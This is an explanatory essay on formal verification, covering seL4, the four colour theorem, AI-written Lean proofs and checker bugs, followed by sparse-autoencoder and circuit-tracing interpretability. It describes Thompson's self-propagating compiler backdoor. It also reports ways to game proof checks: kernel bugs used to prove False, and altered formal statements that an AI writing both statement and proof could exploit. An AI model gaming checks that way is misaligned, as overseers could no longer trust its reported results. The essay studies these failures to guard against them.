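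The whole proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each line of C. It took about 20 person-years, with 11 spent on this kernel and the rest mostly on reusable tools. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only 2.2 person-years. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof effort found another 144.

Klein and colleagues listed what they assumed to be correct without proof: the compiler (the program that translates C into machine instructions), the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code, the handling of the processor's caches, and 1,200 lines that start the kernel up. In 2013 some of them removed the compiler from this list by proving that the compiled kernel matched the C code. Assumptions about hardware are harder to remove. The Spectre attacks, which became public in 2018, steal secrets by measuring how long a processor takes to perform operations,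 and the seL4 proofs do not model time at that level.

Attacking the finished system helps check such assumptions. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* describes how DARPA, a research agency of the Pentagon, put software built with formal methods into a helicopter's flight control computer and invited expert hackers to break in. The software, which included seL4, withstood repeated attempts to take control.

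### Whether anyone should believe such a proof

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against formal program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that a written series of deductions isn't enough to make mathematicians believe a theorem. Mathematicians believe it after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used the result in their own work. Many published proofs turn out to be wrong. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought proofs about programs were too long and boring for anyone to put them through this process. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and comes back to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". They thought he would have little reason to feel more confident. They also expected specifications of real software to be long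 and messy, and people to keep changing the software, so that each proof would soon be out of date.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called the article by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". A more helpful reply is that people can scrutinise the checker and the specification instead of the proof. A checker can have a small core and thousands of users, so it can get the kind of attention that De Millo and his colleagues wanted for proofs.

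There is also some evidence that software with computer-checked proofs has fewer bugs, even when nobody reads the proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, a C compiler proved correct in this way, among the first major successes of large-scale verification. In 2011 Yang, Chen and colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs. After about six years of processor time testing CompCert, they had found errors only in parts the proof didn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a similar test of a data-compression program verified in the proof language Lean. In 105 million runs, the program itself had no memory errors. The paper also reports two bugs outside the proof, including a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program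 relies on.

The worry about specifications has proved more justified. Proving that code matches a specification doesn't prove that the specification describes what people want. The specification of seL4 is more than half as long as the C code, and the first stage of the proof led the team to make about 300 changes to the specification.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, raised a different problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code could notice this. So the attacker adds a second alteration, which makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiles its own source code. After compiling this version once, the attacker deletes both alterations from the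 source. The source code of both programs is now clean, but every new copy of the compiler still contains the alterations, because an altered copy compiled it.

Reading source code cannot reveal an attack hidden in the compiled copy of the compiler. One defence is to compile the compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, use the result to compile the source again, and compare the outcome with the suspect copy. Another is to prove properties of the compiled code directly, as in the 2013 work on seL4. Reading a neural network's source code is also insufficient, even without an attacker, because it doesn't contain the weights.

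### Machine-written proofs and machine-written code

At 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, formal verification took too much work for most projects, but AI has quickly changed this. In 2025, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code could complete many difficult proof steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries, produced with the verification company Theorem.

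The project started from fuzz tests, which run software on huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Claude turned these tests into exact specifications and wrote proofs for 239 entry points. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover all inputs under 64 megabytes and show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude worked on compiled code, so the proofs don't depend on trusting a compiler, and a separate proof checker, Rocq, confirmed them. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, one bug found during the work, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. Fuzz tests would be very unlikely to find it.

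The proofs total about 180 million lines. A typical one has about 600,000, thirty times as many as the proof that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought nobody would read. Presumably nobody will read these either, but verification no longer depends on people reading the proofs. The guarantee is much narrower than the one for seL4, however. An image decoder that produced the same grey square for every file would meet the specification as long as it never crashed. The proofs also assume a simplified model of Linux and of one type of processor, and cover only programs that do one thing at a time.

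Google DeepMind has used AI to prove that compiled code behaves as specified, which is a stronger result than proving that it doesn't crash. *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, from Tom's Hardware, describes this work on the library that encrypts messages in the chat application Signal. AI agents and people drafted specifications of the cryptography, with about 1.2 million lines of Lean to check the mathematics behind it. The agents then wrote 5.3 million lines to prove that the compiled code meets these specifications, and flagged one per cent of the code for people to review.

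Cryptography suits this approach because standards bodies often publish exact descriptions of what an algorithm must do. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), people or AI agents translate such a standard into Lean, people review the translation, and agents write the proofs. The agents don't have to be trustworthy, because Lean checks everything they prove. Lean (2026) quotes an engineer working on Microsoft's cryptographic library: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Most software has no such standard. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first specify how an application should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

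Outside such projects, AI has increased the amount of code faster than people's capacity to read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests (proposed changes that the company accepts into its code). By April 2026, output had nearly doubled and AI was writing about 90 per cent of the proposed changes. Each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review as before. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

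The share of changes that developers later reversed and the number of follow-up fixes both stayed flat, so reading less may have done the company little harm. But these measures only include faults that somebody notices, and this was a single company that was unusually keen on AI. He and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI-generated code weakens developers' understanding of their own software. A developer who barely read a change before approving it may be unable to explain its purpose a year later, even if the names and comments are clear.

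## Checking proofs too long to read

A proof checker has already gone through the 180 million lines of proof that Claude wrote about open-source libraries, so nobody has to read them. This is practical because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding a factor of 8,051 by dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, takes 23 attempts, but confirming that 8,051 = 83 × 97 takes only one multiplication. That multiplication confirms the factors however they were found, so it doesn't show whether someone guessed them or noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).

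### How a proof checker works

A proof checker needs a statement in a formal language, where every expression has exactly one meaning, and a proof written as a list of steps. Fixed rules determine which steps are allowed. One common rule is that anyone who has proved both A and that A implies B may conclude B. The checker compares each step with the rules and outputs yes or no, regardless of whether the argument is elegant or makes sense to anybody.

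*Lean*, de Moura's slides about the proof language he created, gives a tiny example. A whole number n is odd if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k + 1. To prove that 3 is odd, one supplies a value for k, and the checker computes 2k + 1. It accepts the proof if k is 1, because the result is 3, and rejects it if k is 2, because the result is 5.

People rarely write out every step of longer proofs. They write commands such as "simplify this" or "treat each case separately", and programs turn these into the full list of steps. A small program called the kernel then checks those steps, so it matters little that the programs producing them are large and sometimes faulty, or that an AI model may have written the commands.

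### The four colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colours are always enough to colour a flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. It was wrong, but later proofs follow the same plan.

Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few regions as possible. One can arrange for exactly three borders to meet at every corner. Call the number of corners N, borders E and regions F (counting the outside as a region). Each border has two ends, so 3N = 2E. A formula of Euler's adds that N − E + F = 2. Together these give

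average number of sides per region = 2E/F = 6 − 12/F

so at least one region has five sides or fewer. Suppose it has three. Erasing one of its borders leaves a map with fewer regions, for which four colours must be enough. The region's three neighbours use at most three of them, which leaves one for the region itself, so the original map didn't need five colours after all. A similar trick works for four sides. For five, Kempe swapped pairs of colours within patches of the map until a colour became free, but he overlooked that one swap can scramble the patch needed for the next. According to the computer scientist Georges Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, nobody noticed this mistake for ten years, and mathematicians needed nearly a hundred years to repair the proof.

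The repaired proof replaces the single region with larger groups of regions, called configurations. A configuration is reducible if no smallest five-colour map can contain it, for the same sort of reason that such a map can't contain a three-sided region. A list of configurations is unavoidable if every smallest five-colour map would have to contain at least one of them. If every configuration in an unavoidable list is reducible, no map needs five colours.

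In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced such a list. It had 1,834 configurations, and a computer program checked each one, as *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* recounts. The checks are simple but very long, with about 20 million cases for a configuration surrounded by a ring of 14 regions. Appel and Haken analysed about 10,000 further cases by hand to show that the list was unavoidable.

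Many mathematicians were disappointed, because they had expected such a simple statement to have a proof that explained it. Others objected that programmers make mistakes, that it was hard to confirm the program did exactly what the argument required, and that people had found several small errors in the part done by hand. In 1995 Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas published a version with only 633 configurations, which removed most doubts about the theorem. Their proof still depended on code that readers couldn't easily check.

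### Whether an unsurveyable proof gives knowledge

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting Appel and Haken's proof meant changing the concept of proof. He thought a proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could go through it from start to finish and see that the conclusion follows. Nobody could do this with the reducibility calculations. Mathematicians believed the results because a machine had produced them, and they trusted the machine because of evidence about its engineering and its program. Tymoczko concluded that they knew the theorem only empirically, much as physicists know the result of an experiment.

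Tymoczko imagined a community of mathematicians on Mars that includes a genius called Simon. Simon proves many theorems in the usual way, but later announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow. His colleagues start to write "Simon says" as a justification. They may have excellent reasons to trust him, but they are relying on an authority, and Tymoczko thought mathematicians who cite a computer are doing the same.

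Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that being surveyable isn't part of what makes it a proof. If he is right, proofs could be checked another way. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out the same year that long calculations by hand also depend on empirical assumptions, such as that the person calculating made no mistakes. Kempe's proof supports their point, because it was short enough for anyone to survey, yet nobody noticed its error for ten years.

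Another reply distinguishes between searching for a proof and checking it. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* argues that a machine people don't understand at all can give them mathematical knowledge that doesn't rest on experiment, provided that a proof checker that automates human ways of checking has confirmed the proof. This holds even if the proof is too long to survey. On this view, Simon's colleagues wouldn't need to trust him if he handed over all his steps and they had a good checker.

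This reply is persuasive, but it didn't apply to the 1976 proof, because Appel and Haken's program carried out the checks itself and nobody had verified the program. Running it again would have helped little because, as Gonthier notes, a programmer's mistake produces the same wrong result every time.

In 2000 Gonthier set out to prove part of the 1995 code correct. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether he had proved the right thing about it. He saw no solution except to formalise the entire theorem, which he finished doing in 2005 with the proof checker Coq, since renamed Rocq. He wrote a program to test whether a configuration is reducible, and proved in Coq that whenever the program returns yes, the configuration is reducible. Coq could then run the program on all 633 configurations.

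The result removes most of Tymoczko's worry. Gonthier writes in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that a reader needs to understand only about 200 lines of definitions to be sure that the theorem is the right one. People can read the other 60,000 or so "for insight or even entertainment", but don't need to check them. Everyone still has to trust a processor, an operating system, Coq and a compiler, and that trust is empirical. But none of these was built for the four colour theorem, and their other uses test them far more than a referee could test a manuscript. The theorem now seems more certain than most theorems whose proofs people have read.

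Gonthier found some new mathematics while checking the proof, including what he believed to be a new definition of a flat map. But nobody has yet found a proof that lets a person see why four colours are enough.

### Spheres and triples

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, completed with help from Samuel Ferguson. Johannes Kepler had proposed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent. The proof combined hundreds of pages of mathematics with extensive computer calculations. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for four years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not certify it as a whole. *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* (The Indian Express, 2026) recounts that this prompted Hales to look for a way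 to have a computer check the proof. He and more than 20 collaborators completed the formal proof in 2014.

The referees struggled partly because they were exhausted. The journal's editor told Hales that they had "run out of energy". A doubt of one per cent about a result carries over to any later theorem that uses it, and a mathematician who relies on 70 such results has about an even chance of relying on at least one that is false.

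Other proofs contain hardly any argument for people to read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which is whether the whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. Heule and his colleagues published a colouring that works for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, and a reader can confirm it by checking each triple.

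If the numbers go up to 7,825, no such colouring exists. That is much harder to prove, because the proof must rule out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, a number with 2,356 digits. Heule and his colleagues split the problem into about a million cases, and a supercomputer ruled out all of them in about two days. The resulting proof filled 200 terabytes. A separate, simpler program checked it, and another team later confirmed the result with a checker they had proved correct.

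A typical step in such a proof shows, in effect, that if certain numbers are red and certain others blue, some further number can't be either colour. A person could follow any one step, but even all the steps together don't explain why the limit is 7,825 instead of, say, 9,000, and there may be no interesting reason.

### Proofs written by AI

AI has since made very long proofs much more common. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that in 2026 Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The proof has over 13 million lines of Lean, and a repository for another theorem has more than 50 million, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Specialists already understood a proof of Fermat's theorem, the 129 pages that Andrew Wiles published in 1995. More recently, AI has proved theorems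 that had no proof before.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an open problem since the late 1970s. One way to state it uses the permanent and the determinant, two numbers computed from a square table. The permanent is a sum of products of the table's entries, and the determinant is the same sum with half of the products subtracted instead of added. The determinant can be computed quickly, but the proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that month that both companies had supplied versions in Lean. People can therefore rely on the result before they have followed the argument.

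Three days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs for which its value is zero), which are closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published the proof as 17,374,215 lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Reading it at one line per second without a break would take about 200 days.

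Checking the code took about a day. On 21 November the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities exported the proof as inert data, so that no malicious code in the original files could interfere, and ran several independent checkers on it. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled all the files himself. The checker nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche took just over three. A third checker reached its step limit on five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

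Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the hypothesis itself as an assumption. He compared what the files prove with the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. He then tested whether the result also implies other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, as it should if the formal version states the hypothesis correctly.

In Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand all of the arguments. The length of the code exaggerates the difficulty, though, because much of it was unnecessary. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version with about 76,000 lines and a more readable one with about 300,000. Shortening the code this way is safe because a checker will reject any cut that breaks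 the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has used three AI systems to help write an account for mathematicians. The 22 November version is 265 pages long, and several of its intermediate results still lack a readable proof.

A readable account may also not match the proof that was checked. In September 2026 OpenAI released a paper that solves the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, along with a proof in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two do not correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In that case, someone who studies the paper to learn why the result is true is studying an argument that Lean has not checked. Similarly, an explanation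 of a neural network can give the right outputs but describe the wrong steps.

Even a result that is very quick to verify can leave people puzzled. The Jacobian conjecture concerned maps whose formulas are polynomials, such as x² + 3y. It held that if a map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. One can check the counterexample by multiplying out the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. In a post called *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao remarked that it is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. "Digestion" seems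 a good word for the work of understanding an answer that everyone already agrees is right.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has started to require a video in which an author explains the paper, beginning with submissions for 2027. The programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. By November 2026 the conference had 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 at earlier editions. A video is only weak evidence that an author understands the paper, since the author could rehearse an explanation written by an AI, but it is better evidence than a Lean file, which provides none.

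The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* values proofs for both the certainty and the understanding they give. Checking a proof provides the certainty and can sometimes also help with the understanding. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to verify a difficult proof of his own, about which he had "some small lingering doubts". According to a presentation by Lean's developers, the team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. They could work on one step at a time because Lean kept track of what they still had to prove.

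### Bugs in the checker and hidden assumptions

Checking can therefore give certainty without understanding, but only if the statement and the rules are exact and people have good reason to trust the checker. In 2026 people found ways to exploit weaknesses in all three.

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, written with help from AI. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, which failed to check certain parts of some definitions. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan used the same bug to prove "False", from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of his report, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

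The false proof had also passed a second checker, nanoda, which shares no code with Lean's kernel. It passed only a week-old version, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. Using two checkers was still a good idea, since the false proof needed a different bug in each.

Lean's developers have since added con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of consistency. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and the official kernel checked it, so readers still have to trust both. The proof also doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program, so the developers made a version in another programming language and proved that it follows the same algorithm. Length may also become a problem. De Moura says the current way of running independent checkers doesn't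 scale to the largest developments, and people are already proposing libraries of more than a billion lines.

Keeping the trusted program small helps. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in a Lean function that cuts pieces out of text. The bug let a few lines of nonsense receive the blue check marks that Lean displays for a correct proof of Fermat's theorem. The kernel was not at fault. If a proof may rely on ordinary Lean code, a reader has to trust that code too.

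Exact rules are also of little use if an author can add assumptions without anyone noticing. Lean lets users declare new axioms and use a placeholder for steps they haven't proved yet. *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous Sonny, presents seven small files that all compile, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Two of the seven use an extra axiom or the placeholder, and Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms exposes both. Three others have misleading definitions but pass every automated check, including one by an independent kernel, so readers can catch them only by reading the definitions.

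### When the statement is wrong

The Riemann hypothesis shows how small such an error can be. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes its formal statement, which was already in Mathlib before Alpöge started. In this statement, every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero has real part ½, unless s is 1 or −2(n + 1) for some whole number n ≥ 0. The exception for −2(n + 1) is needed because the function has well-known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which Riemann didn't mean to include.

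Suppose somebody carelessly allowed n to be any complex number. Every s equals −2(n + 1) for some complex n, so the exception would cover everything and the statement would place no condition on any number. The altered statement could still be labelled the Riemann hypothesis in the file, but its proof would take only a line or two. Every checker would correctly accept this proof, because the altered statement is true.

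A mistake in a definition does less harm if it makes the theorem false than if it makes the theorem too easy to prove. In Gonthier's definitions, two regions are adjacent if they touch somewhere other than at a corner where three or more regions meet. If touching at a corner were enough, five slices of a pie would all be adjacent and would need five colours, so the formal theorem would be false, and Gonthier would have found out when he couldn't prove it. But if his definition had never counted any two regions as adjacent, one colour would have been enough for every map, and he could have proved the theorem easily despite the mistake.

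Tao warned in February 2026 that subtle errors in a formal statement can allow a proof "on a technicality", particularly if an AI wrote both the statement and the proof. Having other people write the statement beforehand, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis, helps because whoever searches for the proof can't then adjust the statement to make it easier to prove.

A statement can also be exact and correct but weaker than the claim people make about it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a small example. The site, which AI models write, had published 26 Lean files and described what each one proves. Six kernels accepted all the files in their current form. But when the models compared the descriptions with the formal statements, they found 13 descriptions that claimed more than the files prove.

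A similar dispute concerns a much more important result. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. This is part of one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. After physicists working with OpenAI released the Lean code, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post from Columbia University's mathematics department, argued that the code establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. Running more checkers can't settle this, because the disagreement is about whether the theorem in the code is the one the prize problem requires.

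Somebody who understands the subject therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it. In mathematics this is often feasible, because a famous problem usually has a short statement even when its proof is long. Gonthier's readers had to understand about one line in 300. Readers of the proof about the operating-system kernel seL4 have to understand a specification more than half as long as the program, because a kernel does many things and each needs its own exact description.

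## Taking a trained network apart

People can rely on a proof they haven't read because they can read the statement it proves. Nobody has an equivalent statement for the inside of a language model, so researchers have to study its parts to learn what they do. Many started with the neurons in the MLPs. To find out what a neuron responds to, they search a large collection of text for the passages that activate it most strongly.

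For years the results were discouraging. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a small one-layer transformer and found a neuron that was active in academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. When a rater scored the model's neurons for interpretability, the median neuron got 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Image networks also had neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as one in the classifier InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

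Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation has been superposition, and a very small example is enough to show how it works.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to store three features. It could give two of the features a number each, but then it would have no room for the third. Alternatively, it could give each feature a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between them:

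A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the active features by adding their directions. To read a feature out, it multiplies the stored pair by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds the two products. If only A is active, with strength 1, the stored pair is (1, 0). The readout is 1 for A and −0.5 for each of B and C. The −0.5 is interference, since neither B nor C is active. A threshold at zero, which turns negative numbers into zero, removes the interference and leaves exactly the right answer.

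If A and B are both active, the stored pair is (0.5, 0.87). The readouts are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C, which the threshold again turns into zero. The network recovers the right two features, but at half their true strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel and the stored pair is (0, 0).

Whether this arrangement helps depends on how rare the features are. Suppose each is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others. A network that stores only two features makes a mistake whenever the third is active, which is 1 per cent of the time. A network with three directions makes a mistake only when at least two features are active together, on about 0.03 per cent of inputs. If each feature were active on half of all inputs, both networks would make mistakes on half of them. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and others at Anthropic trained small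 networks on problems of this kind, and the networks learned such arrangements when features were rare enough.

The number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A list of 10,000 numbers could therefore represent far more than 10,000 rare features with little interference between them.

This would explain the discouraging results. If the two numbers in the example are the activations of two neurons, the first changes when any of the three features is active, and the second changes when B or C is. Someone who studied one neuron at a time would see only mixtures of features, even though each feature has a definite direction.

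### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover such directions. Researchers choose a place in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer, and collect the activations there for a great many tokens. For each list of activations x, the autoencoder computes the strengths f₁, f₂, … of a large number of candidate features, none of them below zero. It then multiplies each strength by that feature's direction d and adds everything up to get a reconstruction:

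x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + a constant

Training adjusts the directions, and the weights that compute the strengths, to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared difference between the real activations and the reconstruction. The second is a penalty proportional to the total strength of the features, so it favours reconstructions that use few features. Researchers choose λ to set how much accuracy to give up for fewer features. They also fix the length of every direction at one, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making all the strengths tiny and all the directions very long.

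The example with three features helps explain why this can work. When B is active, the stored pair is (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that had learned directions along the axes would need two features, with strengths 0.5 and 0.87, for a total penalty of 1.37λ. One that had learned the direction of B would need a single feature with strength 1, for a penalty of λ. Training tends to find the true directions because their penalty is smaller. Many later versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features may be active at once.

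The autoencoder produces a list of unnamed directions, or features. People or language models then name each feature after the passages that activate it, and test the name by changing the feature's strength. In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in public use, with as many as 34 million candidate features. One corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* recounts that when researchers boosted this feature, Claude mentioned the bridge in its answers no matter how irrelevant it was.

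### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Knowing which features are active in a layer doesn't explain how the model computed them. A transcoder addresses this by imitating an MLP instead of reconstructing activations. It takes the same input as the MLP and is trained to match what the MLP adds to the residual stream. The loss is otherwise the same, so a transcoder approximates the MLP with few features active at a time.

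Each transcoder feature reads along one fixed direction and writes along another, which makes the influence of an earlier feature on a later one easy to calculate:

contribution = strength of earlier feature × (direction it writes · direction later feature reads)

The dot means the same multiplying and adding used to read out features in the small example. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a variant in which a feature can write to its own layer and all later ones. Swapping these features in for every MLP gives a replacement model, which is meant to behave like the original but be easier to read.

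The replacement makes errors, so for each prompt the researchers correct it by adding back whatever the features missed at each layer and text position, and by holding the attention shares at their values in the original model. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the original's output for that prompt. The researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram in which arrows run from the tokens of the prompt, through active features, to the possible next tokens. Each arrow has a number for how much its starting point contributes to its endpoint. Corrections appear as separate points that contribute to the output but have no explanation. Researchers remove the weakest parts of the graph, group similar features together and try to interpret what remains.

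In one case, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph shows that rhyming features were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. These features responded to the sound at the end of "grab it" and contributed to features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" feature then contributed to the last word of the line and to earlier words that led up to it, such as "like". According to TIME, the researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

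The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested this account on the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green", although this doesn't rhyme. Changing activations at the line break changed a word several tokens later, which is good evidence that the model had in some sense planned its rhyme.

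The method's success rate is much less impressive. Without corrections, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of a varied set of prompts. Anthropic's researchers reported that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from that quarter. Even for prompts of a few dozen words, a person needed a few hours to understand the graph. AI agents can probably now do some of this reading, but they can't supply what the graph leaves out. For example, because the method holds attention shares fixed, a graph shows what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended where it did.

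### Where decomposition breaks

**Reconstruction error.** The part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct can look small but matter a great deal. In a 2024 comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq pointed out that inserting one of the best autoencoders then available into a model usually made it predict text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Researchers had mostly reported the damage as a rise in loss, a measure of how bad the model's predictions are. But a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing the loss gets harder as it falls. OpenAI had reported that year that GPT-4, with an autoencoder of 16 million features inserted, performed like a model trained with about 10 per cent of its computing power.

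A model trained with a tenth of the computing power still writes fluent English. The autoencoder may therefore lose mostly the rarer and more difficult abilities, which are often the ones people most want to inspect. Tracing a circuit also requires features in many layers at once, so the errors can build up.

**Features that depend on the method.** When Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with more candidate features, some features split. A feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, became three. One was active mainly on letters, another on digits, and the third on data that encoded ordinary text. Neither version is obviously wrong, so the number of features found in a model depends partly on how many the researcher asks for.

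The loss function also causes a more troublesome kind of error. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". When "short" appears, the loss function penalizes activating both features more than activating one. Training can avoid the extra penalty by adding the direction for S to the direction for "short" and leaving the first feature inactive. In 2024, Chanin and colleagues found such features, which they called absorbed. A person who checked the label "starts with S" against a few examples would think it correct, even though the feature doesn't activate on "short".

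Different training runs also give different features. In 2025 Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features each, different runs shared only 30 per cent of them. Either each run finds a different part of a larger set of true features, or there is no single true set, a possibility that theorists have also raised.

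Researchers have trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. The resulting features scored about as well on standard measures of interpretability as features from trained models. One possible reason is that text has structure which random networks largely preserve. A feature that is active on every mention of Paris may show only that the word "Paris" was in the prompt. Such features can be accurate, but finding many of them is weak evidence that researchers have discovered what a model learned to compute.

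**Behaviour spread over many tokens.** An attribution graph explains the choice of one token and takes all the earlier ones as given. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens before answering feeds each of them back in as input, so an early choice can affect the answer through a long chain of text. At three hours per token, a person would need 1,500 hours, about nine months of full-time work, to read the graphs for a 500-token answer, and would still have to connect the 500 explanations.

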